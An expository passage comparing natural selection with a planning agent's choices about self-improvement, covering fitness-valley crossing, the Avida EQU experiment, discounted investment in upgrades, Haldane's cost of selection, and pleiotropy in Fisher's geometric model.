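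Dividing up a population or concentrating its mutations in bursts can also speed up the crossing. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, found that partly isolated groups help under certain conditions, because a harmful mutation can take over a small group by chance and the whole population then benefits from the first group to cross. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* shows the effect of bursts. If mutations arrive ten times as fast for a tenth of the time, the average rate stays the same, but a two-step adaptation becomes about ten times as frequent when mutations are rare. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* mentions real examples of such crossings, including pairs of mutations in cancers and microbes, and some that have driven waves of pandemics,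 in which the first mutation does harm and the second more than repairs it.

Most of these cases involve viruses, microbes or cancer cells, which have vast populations. Animals with large brains have much smaller populations, and nearly all of them reproduce sexually. Sex can bring together two mutations that arose in different individuals, but it can also separate them again in the next generation. *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) found that a little of this mixing speeds up valley crossing, while a lot slows it down. If the population is large, mixing is frequent and the first mutation is substantially harmful, the expected wait grows exponentially with population size, so in practice the population never acquires the adaptation. Microbes therefore cross valleys by chance much more often than animals with brains do, though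 a small animal population may still drift across a shallow one.

### Evolving computer programs

A valley crossing would take far too long to watch in animals, but researchers can watch one in a computer. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used digital organisms for *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). These are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Every population began with a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. A program that evolved the ability to perform any of nine logic operations received more processing time and so reproduced faster. The easiest operations doubled the rate at which it received processing time, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied that rate by 32.

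EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every position where they match. The organism received the reward for EQU only if it got all 32 positions right, so a partly working EQU operation earned none of that reward. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the easiest of the nine operations.

The researchers ran 50 populations of 3,600 organisms each for the equivalent of nearly 16,000 generations. When they rewarded all nine operations, 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU. When they ran another 50 populations and rewarded only EQU, none of them did. The second set had not simply searched less, since those populations tried about 21 million different programs each on average, compared with about 12 million in the first set. (A result of none in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent, so it doesn't show that EQU can never evolve this way.)

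The simpler operations helped because the programs reused parts of them to perform EQU. In one population the researchers examined closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler operations. No particular simpler operation was essential, however. In 36 other environments, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of them, and EQU still evolved at least once in each, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall.

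The same closely examined population took 111 steps to reach EQU, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The second-to-last step destroyed one of the simplest operations and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that exact program, but one of their offspring acquired the mutation that produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the successful program, EQU stopped working, so EQU depended on a change that had first lowered fitness.

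In 5 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation immediately before EQU was harmful when it appeared, and in 3 of those 5, EQU depended on it. It is therefore slightly too strong to say that each step has to be beneficial. A population can survive an occasional harmful mutation if a beneficial one follows almost at once, but no population in this experiment reached EQU without smaller rewards along the way.

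Some readers might object that Lenski and colleagues rigged the result by rewarding convenient intermediate stages. The researchers reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a fair answer to someone who doubts that complex features can evolve, but it doesn't tell us whether the route to a very intelligent animal contains such stages. The researchers chose what to reward, and fewer intermediate stages may be useful in nature.

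The researchers also wrote an EQU program by hand. It performed the operation with only 19 instructions, but it could not copy itself. They knew what the finished program should do, so the first ten instructions did not have to provide any benefit before they wrote the eleventh.

### When a planner should invest

An agent that can wait for benefits still needs to consider whether each upgrade is worth what it gives up, and it may care less about benefits that come later. Economists represent this with a discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a benefit's value once for each period it has to wait. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit of 5 that arrives three periods from now counts as 5 × 0.9³, or about 3.6.

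If b is the benefit in each period and c is the cost, the agent should invest when

b₀ + d·b₁ + d²·b₂ + … > c₀ + d·c₁ + d²·c₂ + …

Suppose an upgrade costs 2 in each of periods 0, 1 and 2, and then provides 5 in every period from period 3 onwards. If each stage of the upgrade needed a separate mutation, an animal with only the first stage would pay 2 and get nothing, so selection would tend to eliminate it. The planner's answer depends on its discount factor and on how long its task lasts:

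| Discount factor | Task ends | Net value of the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never | about +31 |
| 0.9 | After period 4 | about +1.5 |
| 0.9 | After period 3 | about −1.8 |
| 0.5 | Never | −2.25 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the three payments have a discounted cost of 5.42. An agent with no end date gets discounted benefits of 36.45, so it should go ahead. An agent whose task ends after period 3 benefits only once, and that discounted benefit is 3.6, which is less than the cost. One more period would make the upgrade worthwhile.

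In the last row, an agent that halves the value of everything with each period of delay should refuse the upgrade even if it expects to go on for ever. An agent with no end date breaks even at a discount factor of about 0.66. An agent that doesn't discount at all should still refuse if its task ends after period 3, because it would give up 6 to gain 5.

An agent's horizon is how far ahead its goals give it reason to consider consequences. In the table, a short task and a low discount factor both shorten it. The risk of interruption shortens it too. If there is a 10 per cent chance in each period that someone will shut the agent down or cancel its task, an agent that otherwise wouldn't discount the future should act as if its discount factor were 0.9. This helps to explain why Bostrom makes his strongest claim only about agents with fairly unbounded goals. A system that must answer one question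 by this evening has much less reason to spend the day improving itself, unless the improvement is very quick.

Planning ahead also doesn't justify an upgrade that is a net loss even once it is finished. If the completed upgrade used resources worth 6 in every period and provided a benefit worth 5, waiting longer would only add to the loss. The larger brains that the dwarf hippos lost on their islands were probably like this, and if so, a planner would have given them up too.

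The comparison in the rule leaves out other uses of the same resources. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) says that a roughly rational agent would consider several ways to improve and invest where it expects the highest returns. An upgrade worth 31 is a poor choice if better sensors would be worth 40 and the agent has the resources for only one.

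Yudkowsky also describes how much people disagree about the return, which the example sets at 5. On one view, most interesting problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. An AI system that put its gains back into self-improvement would then get less out of each round, and progress would soon stall. On another view, hominids became much more capable without needing ever greater amounts of evolutionary optimisation, so a system that could improve its own hardware and algorithms might do so very quickly. The rule applies under either view because it bases the decision to invest on the returns, and a farsighted agent facing poor returns should keep its resources.

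### Can evolution anticipate anything?

Some biologists would object that this makes selection sound more short-sighted than it is. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, point out that learning doesn't require knowledge of the future. Learning theory explains how small adjustments in response to past results can give a system knowledge that guides its later behaviour well. They argue that recent formal work links evolution to this kind of learning.

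Evolution can do something similar because the supply of variation also evolves. *Evolutionary connectionism*, by Watson, Mills and colleagues, states that the mechanisms of variation, selection and inheritance "are not fixed over evolutionary time". Changes in how organisms develop affect which new forms mutations are likely to produce. For example, if a lineage of animals has often needed longer legs, and has always needed the front and back legs to match, selection may favour a pattern of development in which one mutation lengthens all four legs together. The next time the lineage needs longer legs, it can adapt in one step, without passing through a stage with mismatched legs.

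This qualifies the contrast between selection and planning. If we say that a thermostat setting embodies a prediction about the weather, we should probably also say that this animal's pattern of development embodies one about legs. A University of Southampton announcement, *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016), goes further and suggests that learning from experience could better explain how natural selection produces such apparently intelligent designs.

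But the pattern of development spread because it had been useful to the animals that already had it. It may also help in new conditions, if they resemble the old ones closely enough or combine familiar elements in a new way. It doesn't let selection keep a change that reduces fitness in every generation until some completely new benefit arrives. A planner can do that, at least if it has a good enough model of how the benefit would come about. For example, people built the first particle accelerators even though none of their ancestors had benefited from one.

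Learning during an animal's lifetime can also help. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the classic demonstration in their 1987 paper, *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. They imagined an organism with twenty brain connections, each either on or off. Only one of the roughly one million possible arrangements was useful. An organism with nineteen connections right did no better than one with none right, so selection could not favour partial progress, and a population could find the answer only by chance.

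Hinton and Nowlan then let genes leave some of the connections undecided. Each organism could try settings for these up to a thousand times during its life, and the sooner it found the right arrangement, the more offspring it tended to have. An organism with ten connections correctly fixed and ten undecided has 1,024 arrangements to try, so it has a good chance of finding the useful one. An organism with eleven correctly fixed and nine undecided has only 512, so it will usually find it sooner. Selection can therefore now favor getting one more connection right.

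*Phenotypic Switching Can Speed up Microbial Evolution* describes a related effect that does not involve learning. In its model, cells can switch to an alternative form in which the first mutation, normally harmful, does no damage. A population can then cross the fitness valley without the usual loss of fitness, which can reduce the time needed by many orders of magnitude.

In both models the partial steps are no longer a burden when they occur, so neither shows selection responding to a future benefit. Learning can help in this way only if it already exists, and it has drawbacks, since the fruit flies that learned well were short-lived. Still, the models show that we shouldn't assume a fitness valley exists just because a trait looks useless when half finished.

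This tends to strengthen the objection from evolution. The more easily evolution can cross fitness valleys or find ways around them, the less plausible it is that great intelligence is rare only because selection couldn't reach it, and the more likely it is that its drawbacks kept it rare. A planner with foresight can still make some improvements that selection would miss, but nobody has shown how many of these are improvements in intelligence.

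### When the forecast is wrong

The planner's advantage also depends on roughly accurate forecasts, and its model may leave out side effects that would have counted against the same change under selection. Bostrom and Sandberg note that health authorities, often relying on large clinical trials, have promoted diets, drugs and treatments that later turned out to do harm. An agent modifying its own mind can make the same kind of mistake, even if it is careful and has good data.

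Suppose the upgrade in the earlier example might fail completely, so that the agent puts in all three instalments and gets nothing back. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end date, the agent should still go ahead if it thinks the chance of success is above about 15 per cent. If its task ends after period 4, that threshold rises to about 78 per cent. An agent with a long horizon can therefore gain on average even if its upgrades often fail, but with a short horizon it needs good evidence that an upgrade will work before it starts.

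The agent may be able to run a reliable test after the first instalment that uses no resources and shows whether the upgrade will work. If the test predicts failure, the agent can stop and lose only 2. The necessary chance of success then falls to about 6 per cent with no end date, and to about 57 per cent if the task ends after period 4. The test restores some of the advantage of selection, because the agent learns what happens before it commits the rest of its resources. Some upgrades will have no such test, perhaps because the problem appears only when the agent relies on the new ability in an unfamiliar situation.

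Selection can also lose beneficial mutations by chance. A new mutation starts in a single individual, which may die in an accident however good its genes are. In the model that Weissman and colleagues use, the chance that a new beneficial mutation survives this early period is roughly equal to its fitness advantage, so a mutation that raises fitness by 10 per cent disappears about nine times out of ten. A large population can recover from this loss because the same mutation will eventually arise again. A single agent that damages its own ability to reason may not get another try, so even a patient agent might reasonably turn down an irreversible upgrade with a high expected value.

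## Costs paid in offspring and costs paid from an agent's resources

An agent may turn down an upgrade because it is too expensive, while a mutation for a larger brain disappears because its carriers leave too few young. This contrast between resources and reproduction combines three separate things. The first is the measure of gains and losses, which under selection is the number of offspring. The second is the resource that runs short, which may be something else, such as food in spring. The third is the number of animals that die or fail to breed before a new variant takes over the population. A planning agent differs on all three, though not always in a way that favours more intelligence.

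### Two steps from a larger brain to more offspring

Yudkowsky divides the evolutionary return on a larger brain into two steps. The extra tissue has to improve cognition, and the better cognition has to lead to more surviving offspring. For a small change, we can write this as a product:

extra offspring per gram of brain = extra cognition per gram × extra offspring per unit of cognition

If the last factor is close to zero, selection will not favour the larger brain even if it makes the animal much cleverer. Yudkowsky mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who had a reputation as the most intelligent person who ever lived and had only one child. One man's family proves very little, but it illustrates that high intelligence need not lead to many offspring. Yudkowsky also imagines a hunter who can already outwit a deer. Extra intelligence would bring the hunter no more meat, so if a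 mutation made the hunter's brain more efficient, selection would tend to favour a smaller brain that used less energy.

Human ancestors apparently did not reach that point for a long time. Their brains became more efficient and grew to several times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that larger brains improved cognition and that better cognition led to more offspring. More recently, selection for larger brains seems to have weakened. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and many people today with larger-than-average heads were born without killing their mothers, so somewhat larger brains were possible. But this limits only the combined return on brain size, and leaves open whether extra tissue had stopped improving cognition or better cognition had stopped adding offspring.

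An agent deciding whether to improve itself would need to know which kind of cost it faces, because it measures progress on its own goal rather than offspring. In the first version of the seed-hiding bird example, the better memory added 0.10 offspring and its extra brain tissue took away 0.15. Suppose the memory recovers 50 more seeds each winter, and the tissue uses 30 seeds' worth of food each spring, when the parents are feeding their chicks. If a seed is worth 0.002 offspring in winter and 0.005 in spring, the effects are again 0.10 and 0.15, so selection removes the variant. But the variant bird ends the year 20 seeds ahead, so an agent whose only goal was to collect seeds, and which didn't care when it got them, should want the better memory.

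This example applies value discordance to a brain. Bostrom and Sandberg discuss a human case, a treatment that improves mathematical ability. Even if greater ability would lower fitness, people might reasonably want it because it could help them find work or because they enjoy mathematics. They also note that people with higher IQ scores have fewer children in many modern societies, which may be another example. But they warn that if evolution could have provided the ability and did not, we should expect it to reduce fitness somehow. We know how the birds lose offspring, but with a real brain we often don't know how an ability would reduce fitness, and in that case the treatment may have an effect that we haven't understood.

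Intelligence can also be less useful for an agent's goal than for producing offspring. An animal may gain offspring by outwitting rivals, predators and prey, all of which may be getting cleverer too. An agent whose goal is to keep one room at 20 degrees has nobody to outwit, and intelligence beyond that of a fairly simple controller would add almost nothing. Value discordance therefore weakens the inference that an agent should reject an enhancement because natural selection did not favour it, but any reason to want the enhancement has to come from the agent's goal and situation.

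### What runs short

Even if an animal and an agent had the same goal, they might face different shortages. Food is the best-supported limit on brains. Bostrom and Sandberg add that the brain shares its supply with other organs that use a lot of energy, and that the brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use about 70 per cent of the energy a human body needs at rest.

Birth and slow maturation together limit the size of human brains. Walking upright keeps the birth canal narrow. More of the brain's growth could happen after birth, but then the child would take longer to mature, which was far riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is now. For the reasons already given, Yudkowsky doubts that birth was an absolute barrier to slightly larger heads, but he thinks it would be enough to explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size.

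Some of these limits have counterparts for an AI system:

| Limit on a larger brain | Nearest counterpart for an AI system | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Electricity, chips and the money to buy them | Fairly well, since a larger system usually uses more for as long as it runs |
| Passage through the birth canal | The memory of a single machine | Poorly, since a system can run across many machines |
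| Slow maturation | Time for training and testing | Partly, since the old version can often keep working in the meantime |
| Danger before adulthood | The chance that someone cancels the project before it pays off | Partly, since a delay increases both kinds of risk |

Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that an AI system might make large gains on existing computers, since brains did not have to grow a hundredfold to get from early hominids to us. But he attributes most of the human advantage to better algorithms, and he says that he knows relatively little about the returns to size alone. His argument is evidence against the view that every gain must need exponentially more hardware, but it isn't enough to work out how many chips a particular agent should buy.

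Cheap energy doesn't settle the matter either, because it can change the benefit of thinking as well as the cost. The birds show this without any change of currency:

| Conditions | Gain from better memory | Loss from extra tissue | Net change in offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original wood | 50 × 0.002 = 0.10 | 30 × 0.005 = 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Food becomes plentiful in spring | 50 × 0.002 = 0.10 | 30 × 0.001 = 0.03 | +0.07 |
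| Food becomes plentiful all year | 50 × 0.0005 = 0.025 | 30 × 0.001 = 0.03 | −0.005 |

Plentiful food in spring makes it easier to meet the brain's energy needs. If food is plentiful all year, hidden seeds also become much less important, so the variant loses again, but only narrowly. Cheap computing could have a similar effect on an AI system by lowering the price of both a more capable model and a long brute-force search that the existing model could run instead.

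Bostrom and Sandberg's category of changed trade-offs covers new demands as well as new resources. Hunter-gatherers seem to have had little need to count beyond five or ten, but someone who can't do basic arithmetic today is at a serious disadvantage. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a greater capacity for abstract symbols might now be worth having even if it left less of the brain for processing smells or finding landmarks. If selection never rewarded an ability, its absence in animals is weak evidence about its value to an agent that needs it. But an agent that can use a calculator or database may have less need to build the ability into itself.

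### Haldane's cost of selection

A useful variant spreads through a population as its carriers replace everyone else, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the cost of this replacement in 1957. He began with a difficulty familiar to cattle breeders, who can't cull even half their cows in a generation because each cow has so few calves. In nature too, strong selection on many traits at once would leave hardly any survivors. If selection on each of ten independent traits spared half of a population, only one individual in 1,024 would survive.

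Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, set out the calculation for a haploid population, in which each individual has a single copy of each gene. N is the size of the population and p is the fraction of it that carries the better variant. For every carrier that survives to breed, 1 − s of the others do, so s is the disadvantage of not having the variant. In each generation, the non-carriers suffer this many deaths that they would have avoided if they had been carriers:

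selective deaths = s × (1 − p) × N

These deaths make the variant more common. When s is small, p rises in each generation by about

rise in p = s × p × (1 − p)

Dividing the deaths by the rise gives N/p deaths for each unit by which p increases. The s cancels. Adding up N/p as p climbs from its starting value, p₀, to 1 gives the total:

total selective deaths = −N × ln(p₀)

If the variant starts in one individual out of 10,000, then −ln(0.0001) is about 9.2. Replacing the old variant therefore takes selective deaths equal to about 9.2 times the population, spread over many generations. For 10,000 birds, that means about 92,000 deaths, counting each chick that never hatched as a death. Half of these deaths occur before the variant reaches 1 per cent of the population.

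The strength of selection makes almost no difference to the total number of selective deaths, because a slight advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations to spread. The total depends mainly on how rare the variant was at the start. If a tenth of the population already has it, the total falls to 2.3 times the population size.

In a diploid population, where each individual has two copies of each gene, the cost for the same starting frequency is about 18.4 if each copy has the same effect. Haldane allowed for cases with higher costs and settled on 30 as a typical figure. He also guessed that most species could not sustain selective deaths of more than about 10 per cent per generation. Dividing 30 by 0.1 gave him a maximum rate of one completed replacement every 300 generations.

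### Why the speed limit is probably looser

If natural selection could replace genes no faster than Haldane estimated, at one every 300 generations, animals might lack great intelligence simply because there has been too little time to replace all the necessary genes. Later biologists found several reasons to doubt that rate, although his estimate of each replacement's cost in offspring has held up better.

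Haldane compared the average individual with an ideal one that carried every useful variant spreading at the time. Warren Ewens pointed out in 1970 that such an individual is unlikely to exist. In a population of a million, the fittest individual is probably about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. When Ewens compared the average with this more realistic individual, and assumed that each variant gave a 1 per cent advantage, the minimum gap between replacements fell to around 20 generations.

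John Maynard Smith argued in 1968 that one death can count towards many gene replacements. If the least fit half of a population dies, each of those animals may lack several useful variants, so its death helps all of them to spread. However, his model also assumed that the survivors could always produce enough young to refill the population. Matheson and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear how much of the faster evolution came from counting each death towards several replacements and how much from the unlimited supply of young.

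Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein rebuilt the limit in 1971 without Haldane's ideal individual. They asked how many young a population could afford to lose. If each adult in a haploid population produces k young that escape all other causes of death, the minimum gap is

generations between replacements = −ln(p₀) / ln(k)

With Haldane's 10 per cent, k is 1.1 and the gap is about 97 generations for a variant that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000. If k were 2, the gap would be about 13 generations. The gap therefore depends heavily on how many spare young there are, and Haldane had very little evidence about that.

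Matheson and colleagues estimated the share of deaths that were selective, using data from an experiment in which researchers had grown 517 genetic types of thale cress, a small weed, under eight combinations of location, water and crowding. The share ranged from 8.5 per cent to 95 per cent and was highest for crowded plants in Madrid that received little water. This suggests that Haldane's 10 per cent may be far too low, at least for a plant with many seeds in an experiment that removed many ordinary dangers. Large-brained mammals have few young, so they may be able to lose fewer to selection. Matheson and colleagues also show that no general formula gives the limit when selection acts at several stages of life.

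Haldane's cost probably doesn't explain the present size of guppy brains. The original stock already carried variants for larger brains, and if these were fairly common, they could have spread with few selective deaths. Very large increases in intelligence might need many rare mutations, in which case Haldane's limit on the speed of evolution could matter more.

### How long a useful mutation takes to spread

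The same logarithm gives the time a mutation needs. If each copy raises fitness by a small fraction s, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by about that fraction in every generation, so

generations = (1/s) × ln(final ratio / starting ratio)

An increase from 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent changes the ratio from about 1:10,000 to 1:1. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.21. Dividing this by advantages of 0.001 and 0.1 gives the 9,200 and 92 generations mentioned earlier.

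Bostrom and Sandberg, who give these figures, describe the mutation as recessive, which doesn't fit. A recessive mutation helps only individuals with two copies, and these are extremely rare at first. If one copy in 10,000 is the mutation, only about one individual in 100 million has two. The rise in each generation is then about s × p² × (1 − p), which gives much longer times:

| Advantage | Each copy helps | Only two copies help |
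|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 9,200 generations | about 10 million generations |
| 10% | about 92 generations | about 100,000 generations |

The word "recessive" would still be wrong if 0.01 per cent and 50 per cent referred to individuals with two copies of the mutation rather than to its share of all copies of the gene. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, the spread would still take about 104,000 generations. Bostrom and colleagues keep both the word and the figure of 9,200 generations in their 2021 revision. The figures are correct for a mutation that helps whenever it is present. The general point that mutations spread slowly still holds, and it is much stronger for recessive ones, although in a real population chance would largely decide what happened to such a rare mutation.

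### How much selection can learn in a generation

The limit can also be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* repeats the argument that if each pair of parents has 16 children and 2 survive, a population can gain at most 3 bits of genetic information per generation. Selection keeps one child in eight, and picking one possibility out of eight takes 3 bits. In 1995, Robert Worden had put the usual rate at a small fraction of a bit per generation and claimed that his result held for sexual reproduction.

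The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999 using an idealised model. In it, a population that relies on mutation alone gains up to roughly 1 bit per generation. If parents mix their genes through sex, the gain can be of the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. That is about 100 bits for a genome of 10,000 bits, and about 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million. Mixing helps because some offspring inherit unusually many bad variants, and the death of one such offspring removes many of them at once.

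An addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit* reports that a computer simulation of a sexual population did not match the essay's limit. A rewritten version of the program suggested that such a population could maintain much more genetic information than the essay claimed. This agrees with MacKay's model, though real genes interact in ways these simple models leave out. Nearly all animals with large brains reproduce sexually, so it would be a mistake to apply the 1-bit limit to them.

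The number of bits also doesn't measure how useful each one is. When a bird starves in winter, selection acts in the same way whether its memory was poor or its wing was broken. A planner can also learn why an attempt failed. For example, a programmer whose new search procedure fails can look for the step that went wrong and change only that step.

### What failed trials cost an agent

Most of Haldane's cost comes from spreading a successful mutation through a population, and a failed mutation causes far fewer deaths. Suppose a harmful mutation arises in one individual of a haploid population of constant size and lowers survival by a fraction s. On average it has about 1/s carriers in total before it disappears, and a fraction s of them die because of it, causing about one death in all. The number is about the same for a milder mutation, which kills a smaller share of its carriers but lasts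 longer. A population of 10,000 birds therefore loses about one bird to each failed mutation and about 92,000 to a successful one that starts in a single bird.

A single agent that finds a better method can start using it without having to replace a population. If the agent is software, someone can install the same change in every copy. This gives self-improvement an advantage over natural selection when a change succeeds, but natural selection may have the advantage when a change fails.

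A failed trial uses up some of an agent's computing, money and time, even when the agent runs it on a copy of itself. If the only way to test a new design is to train a large system from scratch, one failure may use up most of the budget. Medicine gives some idea of how much harm mistakes can do. Bostrom and Sandberg cite estimates that medical treatment causes 2 to 4 per cent of all deaths in the United States.

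Even a small risk of permanent damage adds up over many upgrades. If each upgrade makes an agent 10 per cent more effective but has a 2 per cent chance of permanently ruining it, each looks worthwhile on average, because 0.98 × 1.10 is about 1.08. After 35 upgrades, though, the agent has only about a 49 per cent chance of still being intact. An agent can reduce the danger by saving its earlier version, as long as someone notices the damage and can still restore the copy. The agent may not notice the damage itself if the upgrade has impaired its judgement.

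## Linked biological traits and separable upgrades

An agent that has saved its earlier version can sometimes undo a bad upgrade completely. Animals can't do this, and their genes also make it hard to change one ability without changing others. Biologists use the term pleiotropy for one gene or mutation affecting several traits. If a mutation for better memory also weakens the heart, selection may remove it even though the better memory would have been worth the energy it used.

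A software agent may be able to avoid this problem with separable upgrades, improvements that someone can add, test and remove without disturbing the rest of the system. If evolution had few such upgrades available, the rarity of great intelligence in animals is weaker evidence about what such an agent should do. But evolution also has ways of keeping traits separate, and some changes to AI systems have side effects well outside the ability developers wanted to improve.

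### Why changing one trait often changes others

Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, describes two ways in which one mutation can affect several traits. The mutation may affect each trait separately. For example, the eye and the heart both use a protein called αB-crystallin, apparently for unrelated purposes, so a mutation that cuts the protein short can cause both cataracts and heart disease. Alternatively, one effect may lead to another. The sickle-cell mutation deforms red blood cells, which then block small blood vessels, and the blockages damage organs.

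The guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and we don't know which of these patterns they fit. If the larger brain used energy that would otherwise have gone to the gut and offspring, enough extra food might remove most of the disadvantage. If the same genes shape the brain and the gut separately, extra food wouldn't help. Plentiful electricity would likewise meet the extra energy needs of an AI system's upgrade, but it wouldn't prevent any separate side effects.

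Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the ε4 variant of the apolipoprotein E gene, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age but also makes childhood diarrhoea less common and may protect cognitive development. They think evolution usually resolves such conflicts eventually, for instance through other genes that counteract the harmful effect, but this can take a long time. Zhang treats it as an open question how far pleiotropy permanently limits evolution.

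Growth also links traits. A brain develops alongside the rest of the body and from the same genes, and the animal has to stay alive throughout. A change to a protein affects every tissue that uses it, but a change to the DNA that controls where a gene is active may affect only one. Zhang reports evidence that body shape evolves more often through changes in this control than through changes in proteins.

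### Materials that evolution can't use

Bostrom and Sandberg use the term "fundamental inability" for cases where no combination of genes could have produced an improvement. DNA codes for proteins, which work in water and exert only weak chemical forces. Adding two carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy released by the reaction that powers most enzymes, so animals don't have diamond teeth. Some bacteria make microscopic metal crystals but can't join them into solid metal. Evolution probably couldn't have produced high-performance silicon chips either, although an animal might have benefited from having one attached to its brain.

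Bostrom and Sandberg add that if evolution could have produced the same effect by some other means, we still need to explain why it didn't. A chip would give an animal more computation, but evolution can also provide that by adding nerve cells. Evolution's fundamental inability to build a chip may explain why no animal calculates as fast as a computer, but it doesn't explain why so few animals have larger brains.

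### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher proposed a simple model of why linked traits might slow evolution. The model treats an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Another point represents the best possible combination of traits, and an organism's fitness depends only on its distance z from that point. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, so it almost always changes every trait at least slightly.

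*Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of reading-group notes, derives the chance that a mutation is an improvement. If the number of traits, n, is about ten or more, the chance is approximately

chance of improvement = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the normal distribution function, the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x.

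The formula comes from comparing two distances. In a space with many dimensions, a random step goes mostly sideways, and the part of it that points towards or away from the optimum is typically only about r/√n. Going sideways takes the organism further from the optimum, by about r²/2z. The mutation is an improvement only if it also moves the organism towards the optimum by more than this. For mutations a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum (r = 0.1z), the figures are:

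| Number of traits | Typical movement towards or away from the optimum | Movement towards it needed to break even | Chance of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2% of z | 0.5% of z | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.5% of z | 0.5% of z | 0.16 |
| 2,500 | 0.2% of z | 0.5% of z | 0.006 |

Smaller mutations are more likely to be improvements. If r is only 0.01z, the chance of improvement for an organism with 2,500 traits is back to 40 per cent. But a mutation that brings only a tiny gain is very likely to disappear by chance while still rare. According to the notes, adaptation is fastest with intermediate-sized mutations, which by the formula have about a 17 per cent chance of being improvements.

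### Orr's cost of complexity

Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*, used Fisher's model to calculate how quickly a population's fitness rises. He found that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits, so an organism with twice as many traits adapts at most half as fast if its mutations are the same size. The effect is larger than Fisher's formula alone suggests. In a complex organism, fewer mutations are improvements, the improvements tend to be smaller, and smaller improvements are less likely to spread.

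With r = 0.1z again, a given mutation is 2.5 times less likely to improve an organism with 400 traits than one with 25. Under the rate formula in the reading-group notes, an organism with 400 traits approaches the optimum about 70 times more slowly than one with 25, and an organism with 2,500 traits about 27,000 times more slowly.

If these figures applied to real animals, almost any improvement to a complicated animal would evolve extremely slowly, which would easily answer the objection from evolution. But it would also be hard to explain how complicated animals evolved at all. Zhang calls Fisher's model a toy model that nobody should expect to reflect biological reality, and the obvious assumption to doubt is that every mutation affects every trait.

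### How many traits a gene affects

Researchers have tested this assumption by counting the traits that change when they delete or silence a gene, or by finding which stretches of DNA go with differences in which traits. Most genes turn out to affect few of the traits examined, and a small number affect many. Zhang's review gives these medians:

| What researchers examined | Number of traits | Median number affected |
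|---|---|---|
| Stretches of DNA linked to differences in mouse skeletons | 70 | 6 |
| Deleted yeast genes and the form of the cell | 279 | 7 |
| Silenced nematode genes and the early embryo | 44 | 4 |
| Deleted mouse genes and the animal's form and physiology | 308 | 6 |
| Human genes linked to diseases and other differences | 558 | 5 |

The human figure leaves out genes with no detectable effect on any of the 558 traits. The two human genes that affected the most traits each affected 123.

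These counts are probably too low, because an effect can be too small to measure and still matter to selection. If a 1 per cent change in a trait alters fitness by 0.1 per cent, selection in a population with an effective size of a million can influence a mutation that changes the trait by as little as 0.001 per cent. Almost no laboratory method could detect a change that small. Zhang also points out that nobody could refute the claim that every gene affects every trait, since its defenders can always say the measurements weren't sensitive enough.

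If a typical mutation affects the same small proportion of traits in simple and complex organisms, Orr's calculation still gives a cost of complexity, but a lower one. In *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*, Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010) analysed large numbers of yeast, nematode and mouse mutants and found that genes affecting more traits also tend to have a larger effect on each one. This pattern reduces the cost further, because larger effects can bring larger gains. With effects of the size seen in yeast, adaptation is fastest when mutations affect an intermediate number of traits, so some pleiotropy may speed it up.

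None of these studies counted the side effects of mutations that improve learning. The fruit flies bred for better learning had shorter lives, so some side effects exist, but we don't know whether they are worse than those of mutations that lengthen a leg or thicken a coat.

### How evolution keeps traits apart

Evolution can also reduce the links between traits. In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wagner and Altenberg (1996) brought together work on this problem from biology and computer science. They called an organism's design modular if each gene mostly affects traits that serve a single function. A modular animal could evolve a better eye without much risk to its liver. They reviewed several models of how modularity might have evolved but thought that biologists knew too little at the time to judge between them.

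One proposal is that modularity evolves when organisms repeatedly face the same smaller tasks in new combinations. Kashtan and Alon tested this in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) by evolving simulated logic circuits and changing the goal every 20 generations, with each new goal combining the same smaller tasks differently. The circuits evolved a separate module for each task and adapted quickly when the goal changed. Circuits that evolved towards a fixed goal were usually not modular.

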